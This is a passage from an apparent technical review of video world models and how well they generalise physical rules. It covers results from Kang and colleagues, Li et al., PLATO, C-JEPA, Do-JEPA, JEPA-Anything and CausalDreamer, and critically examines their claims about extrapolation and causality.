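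They concluded that the models imitate the closest training example. When the training balls moved at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0, a ball that started at a speed between those ranges tended to speed up or slow down towards one of them. In another experiment, the training balls moved at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, in both directions. Given a slower ball moving right, the model sometimes made it reverse direction. A rightward velocity of 1, for example, is closer to 2.5 than to −2.5, so the model can't simply have been choosing the nearest velocity. Imitating the closest example describes the pattern of errors, but the mechanism that produces them is less clear.

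After training on red balls and blue squares, the models also turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares, in all 1,400 test cases. In similar tests with other pairs of attributes, the models relied most on colour, then size, velocity and shape. The training videos fit two rules equally well, that objects keep their shape and that red objects are balls. The experiment shows which rule these networks learn when the data fit both.

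The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. In a more complex simulator, each video contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible sets. Kang and colleagues trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of these sets and tested them on 10 others. People judged 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal after training on 6 sets, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. The 6 sets already included every pair of object types, so seeing each pair in training was not enough. The number of videos also grew with the number of sets, from 0.6 million to 6 million, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to variety alone. In a simpler test, the model had trained on collisions between balls and on a red ball bouncing off a wall, but never on both together. It correctly predicted that a blue ball would bounce off the wall after a collision.

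### Extrapolation with built-in motion

Later work on the same simulator shows that a model can extrapolate if its architecture contains the right assumptions. *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) represents each frame by the positions and sizes of its visual features. The model calculates velocity and acceleration by subtraction from three frames. A network predicts only how the acceleration changes, and fixed arithmetic then updates the velocity and position.

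If a feature is at 0, 5 and 10 in successive frames, its velocity is 5 and its acceleration is 0. When the network outputs zero, the arithmetic gives 15 for the next frame, whatever speeds the training videos contained. Zero is also the right output for a ball falling under constant gravity, because its acceleration doesn't change.

The table gives position errors averaged over five tasks, inside and outside the training range. The baseline is the smallest diffusion model Kang and colleagues used.

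| Model | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion baseline | 0.069 | 0.369 |
| Full model | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Without the built-in arithmetic | 0.104 | 0.273 |
| With ordinary image features instead of positions | 0.062 | 0.151 |

Both parts of the design contribute. The collision task is the most informative about learning because the network itself has to produce the sudden change in velocity. After the impact, the full model's error was 0.063 inside the range and 0.104 outside it, while the baseline's was 0.070 inside and 0.333 outside.

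After training only on red balls moving right, the model also correctly predicted the motion of a blue square moving left. Its decoder draws each new frame by shifting the pixels of the last observed one, so colour and shape carry over automatically. Li and colleagues therefore show that the videos contain enough information to extrapolate from, given these assumptions, but they do not show that training on prediction alone would find the law. They tested only simple simulated objects.

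More general video models still have trouble with unfamiliar events. *Apple-π* (2026) found that these models did worse when several physical laws applied in succession than when one did, and worse on real footage than on simulations. In *ACWM-Phys* (2026), a video model given actions as input became less accurate in unfamiliar conditions, especially with deforming materials, particles and complicated robots.

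Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 clips of real accidents and cut each one at the moment the accident became unavoidable. Without further guidance, video models tended to continue the clips as routine actions, so that a stumbling child might run on. Their continuations came closer to the real outcome when the prompt described what was about to go wrong. A language model had written that description from the same early frames, so the warning signs were visible. But the improvement shows only that the video models can depict an accident, since the prompt supplies the prediction.

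### Giving each object its own code

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier ablation that tested whether it helps to represent objects separately. Its model, PLATO, gives each object in a frame its own code of 16 numbers and predicts each object's next code from all the objects' past codes. For comparison, the researchers trained versions with a single code for the whole scene. The larger of these had a code of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight object codes together, and its predictor had about four million more parameters than PLATO's.

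They used a surprise test designed to avoid the weakness of teleports. Each impossible video joins the start of one possible video to the end of another at a frame that both contain. In each set of four videos, the two possible videos therefore have exactly the same pairs of successive frames as the two impossible ones, so a model that only copies the previous frame has the same total error on both. The table shows how often the models were more surprised by the impossible videos, averaged over five training runs. Guessing gives 50%.

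| Principle | PLATO | Single scene code |
|---|---|---|
| Objects follow continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects change direction only as inertia allows | 73% | 69% |
| Objects do not vanish | 68% | 51% |
| Objects do not pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep their shape and other properties | 66% | 49% |

Piloto and colleagues then tested PLATO, without retraining, on another group's videos. These contained unfamiliar objects, such as rabbits and bowling pins, and a plank that swung upwards. PLATO scored between 77% and 97% on the three types of event. In earlier informal work, the advantage of object codes was much smaller when the test events resembled the training videos. This suggests that object codes help most with new situations.

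However, PLATO received the true outline of each object in every frame, matched to the same object in the previous frame, so it did not have to learn which pixels belong together. The results are therefore mainly evidence about dynamics rather than perception. The outlines alone don't explain them, because PLATO showed no surprise effect before its predictor was trained.

### Hiding one object from the model

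C-JEPA, the model in *Causal-JEPA*, also represents objects separately but learns to find them without labels. A frozen encoder divides each frame into a fixed number of "slots", each a list of numbers that ideally describes one object. During training, the method hides the slots of some randomly chosen objects in every past frame except the earliest, which identifies the hidden objects for the predictor. The predictor fills in the hidden slots and forecasts every object's future slots, and the loss is the squared error on both. After training, the model forecasts from the full past.

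When two balls of equal mass collide head-on without losing energy, they swap velocities. If ball A arrives at 2 pixels per frame and leaves at −1, the predictor can infer that a hidden ball B arrived at −1 and left at 2, so learning how the balls interact helps reduce the loss. When B is visible, the predictor can fit most frames without a collision rule by continuing B's own motion.

The main test used the CLEVRER questions about colliding objects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened without a certain object. VideoSAUR and SAVi are slot encoders.

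| Objects hidden | VideoSAUR | SAVi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 34.1% |

The best number of objects to hide differed between the two encoders. With SAVi, hiding four of the seven slots was worse than hiding none, probably because too little information remained. Hiding random slots, or parts of slots over time, sometimes worked as well as hiding whole objects.

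Masking also improved planning on PushT. A model with 196 image patches per frame succeeded in 91.3% of trials. Replacing the patches with object slots, which cut the input to about 1% of its size, lowered success to 60.7%. A JEPA-style predictor raised it to 76.0%, and masking one object added another 12.7 points, bringing it to 88.7%. Planning with slots was more than eight times as fast as with patches.

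### Is masking a causal intervention?

Masking changes the predictor's input but not the recorded events. A model trained on video of the two dials from the earlier example could learn to fill in a hidden dial perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when someone turns the other dial by hand.

Masking can't reveal the direction of cause and effect either. In the earlier example of the correlated variables X and Y, the best guess for the hidden one is 0.8 times the visible one whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so the masking loss is the same in both cases. In the collision, the predictor may likewise infer a cause from its effect, such as ball B's earlier velocity from ball A's later one.

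The counterfactual scores are weaker evidence than their name suggests. C-JEPA extends each CLEVRER video from 128 frames to 160 with all its objects present, and never simulates the scene with an object removed. A separate network then learns to answer questions from the extended trajectories. C-JEPA's better scores show that its trajectories are more useful to this network, perhaps because they describe collisions more accurately.

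The February 2026 version of *Causal-JEPA* had "Latent Interventions" in its title. This later became "Latent Masking", but the conference abstract still refers to latent interventions. In the body of the paper, "causal" means that past states predict future ones in a way that stays stable under masking, and the paper disclaims any proof that the method identifies true causes. That limited use of the word is defensible, but C-JEPA has not been shown to be causal in the sense of predicting what happens when someone changes a variable.

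### Training on actual interventions

Resani and Shi designed Do-JEPA as an alternative that intervenes in the simulated world itself. They save a simulator's exact state and run it twice from there, once with an action and once with a reference action, such as doing nothing. The model learns to predict the difference between the two futures. Because everything else is the same, the action must have caused that difference.

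Do-JEPA beat a reimplementation of C-JEPA's masking in all three training runs when both used slots from C-JEPA's own encoder. Its error was 30% lower for ordinary forecasts and 12% lower for the effects of actions that moved the block.

For a stricter comparison, Resani and Shi trained another model on the same pairs of runs as ordinary examples, without asking it to predict the difference. They then changed the block's mass and friction in a task where a robot finger pushes a block. The loss on differences reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20% but raised the error in ordinary forecasts by just over 50%. Adding the loss only in a short final stage of training avoided this increase and still reduced the error in effects by 13%. The method needs a simulator that can restore its exact state, which isn't possible with real robots.

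*JEPA-Anything* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested new combinations of interventions in a version of Pong. Between frames, the experimenters changed some of the game's variables and told the model which ones. In training, the model learned each type of change, but some combinations never appeared. JEPA-Anything splits the latent into orthogonal parts, each with its own predictor.

| Interventions | Standard JEPA, error | JEPA-Anything, error | Reduction |
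|---|---|---|---|
| Single, familiar | 0.00954 | 0.00622 | 34.8% |
| Combined, unseen | 0.00944 | 0.00822 | 12.9% |

The standard model's error was no higher on the unseen combinations than on single changes, whereas JEPA-Anything's error rose by about a third. The absolute gap in error between the two models shrank to just over a third of its size on single changes. The split latent helps with new combinations, but most of its benefit seems specific to the kinds of change in the training data.

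### A banana, new mazes and new games

In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) tested one model on several kinds of novelty. They divided the latent of a pretrained video world model into four groups, according to whether the information responds to actions and whether it matters for reward. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and only the two reward-relevant groups feed a reward predictor. They then fine-tuned the pretrained dynamics model on the new latents.

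The table gives average planning scores, where 0 is the level of random actions and 1 is that of an expert.

| Change from training | Tasks | Pretrained model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Background | 2 | 0.088 | 0.246 |
| Object | 1 | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| Maze layout | 3 | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| New environment | 4 | 0.028 | −0.055 |

CausalDreamer helped most when the background or the object changed. Independent evidence supports the background result. When Jha and colleagues changed only the background, 74–79% of the resulting change in the latent was in the groups meant for information irrelevant to reward, compared with about 45% in the corresponding parts of the original latent.

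The object result is less secure. It comes from a single task, in which a robot pushes a banana instead of a cube, with 20 episodes per model and no significance test. If each episode either matched the expert or went no better than random actions, four or five good episodes would be enough to produce CausalDreamer's score of 0.222. CausalDreamer also scored only 0.072 with the familiar cube. A model is unlikely to have learned more about a new object than about the one it trained on, so the banana task may be easier or the score may be partly luck. For the unchanged tasks, Jha and colleagues included a control with the same amount of extra training but an undivided latent, which scored 0.167, but they report no such control for the banana.

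The three rearranged mazes consist of familiar parts, yet CausalDreamer did worse than the pretrained model on all of them. In new environments, neither model planned meaningfully better than random, so neither had learned rules general enough to use in an unfamiliar game. This result is weak evidence about whether the models had learned the rules of their training environments, because each new game has its own dynamics and rewards, which the models had to infer from only a text description and a short history of frames.

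The division into controllable and uncontrollable groups is also less strict than the names suggest. The fine-tuned dynamics model can use the action to predict all four groups, and Jha and colleagues did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions. As with C-JEPA, "causal" describes the aim of the design more than what the experiments measured.
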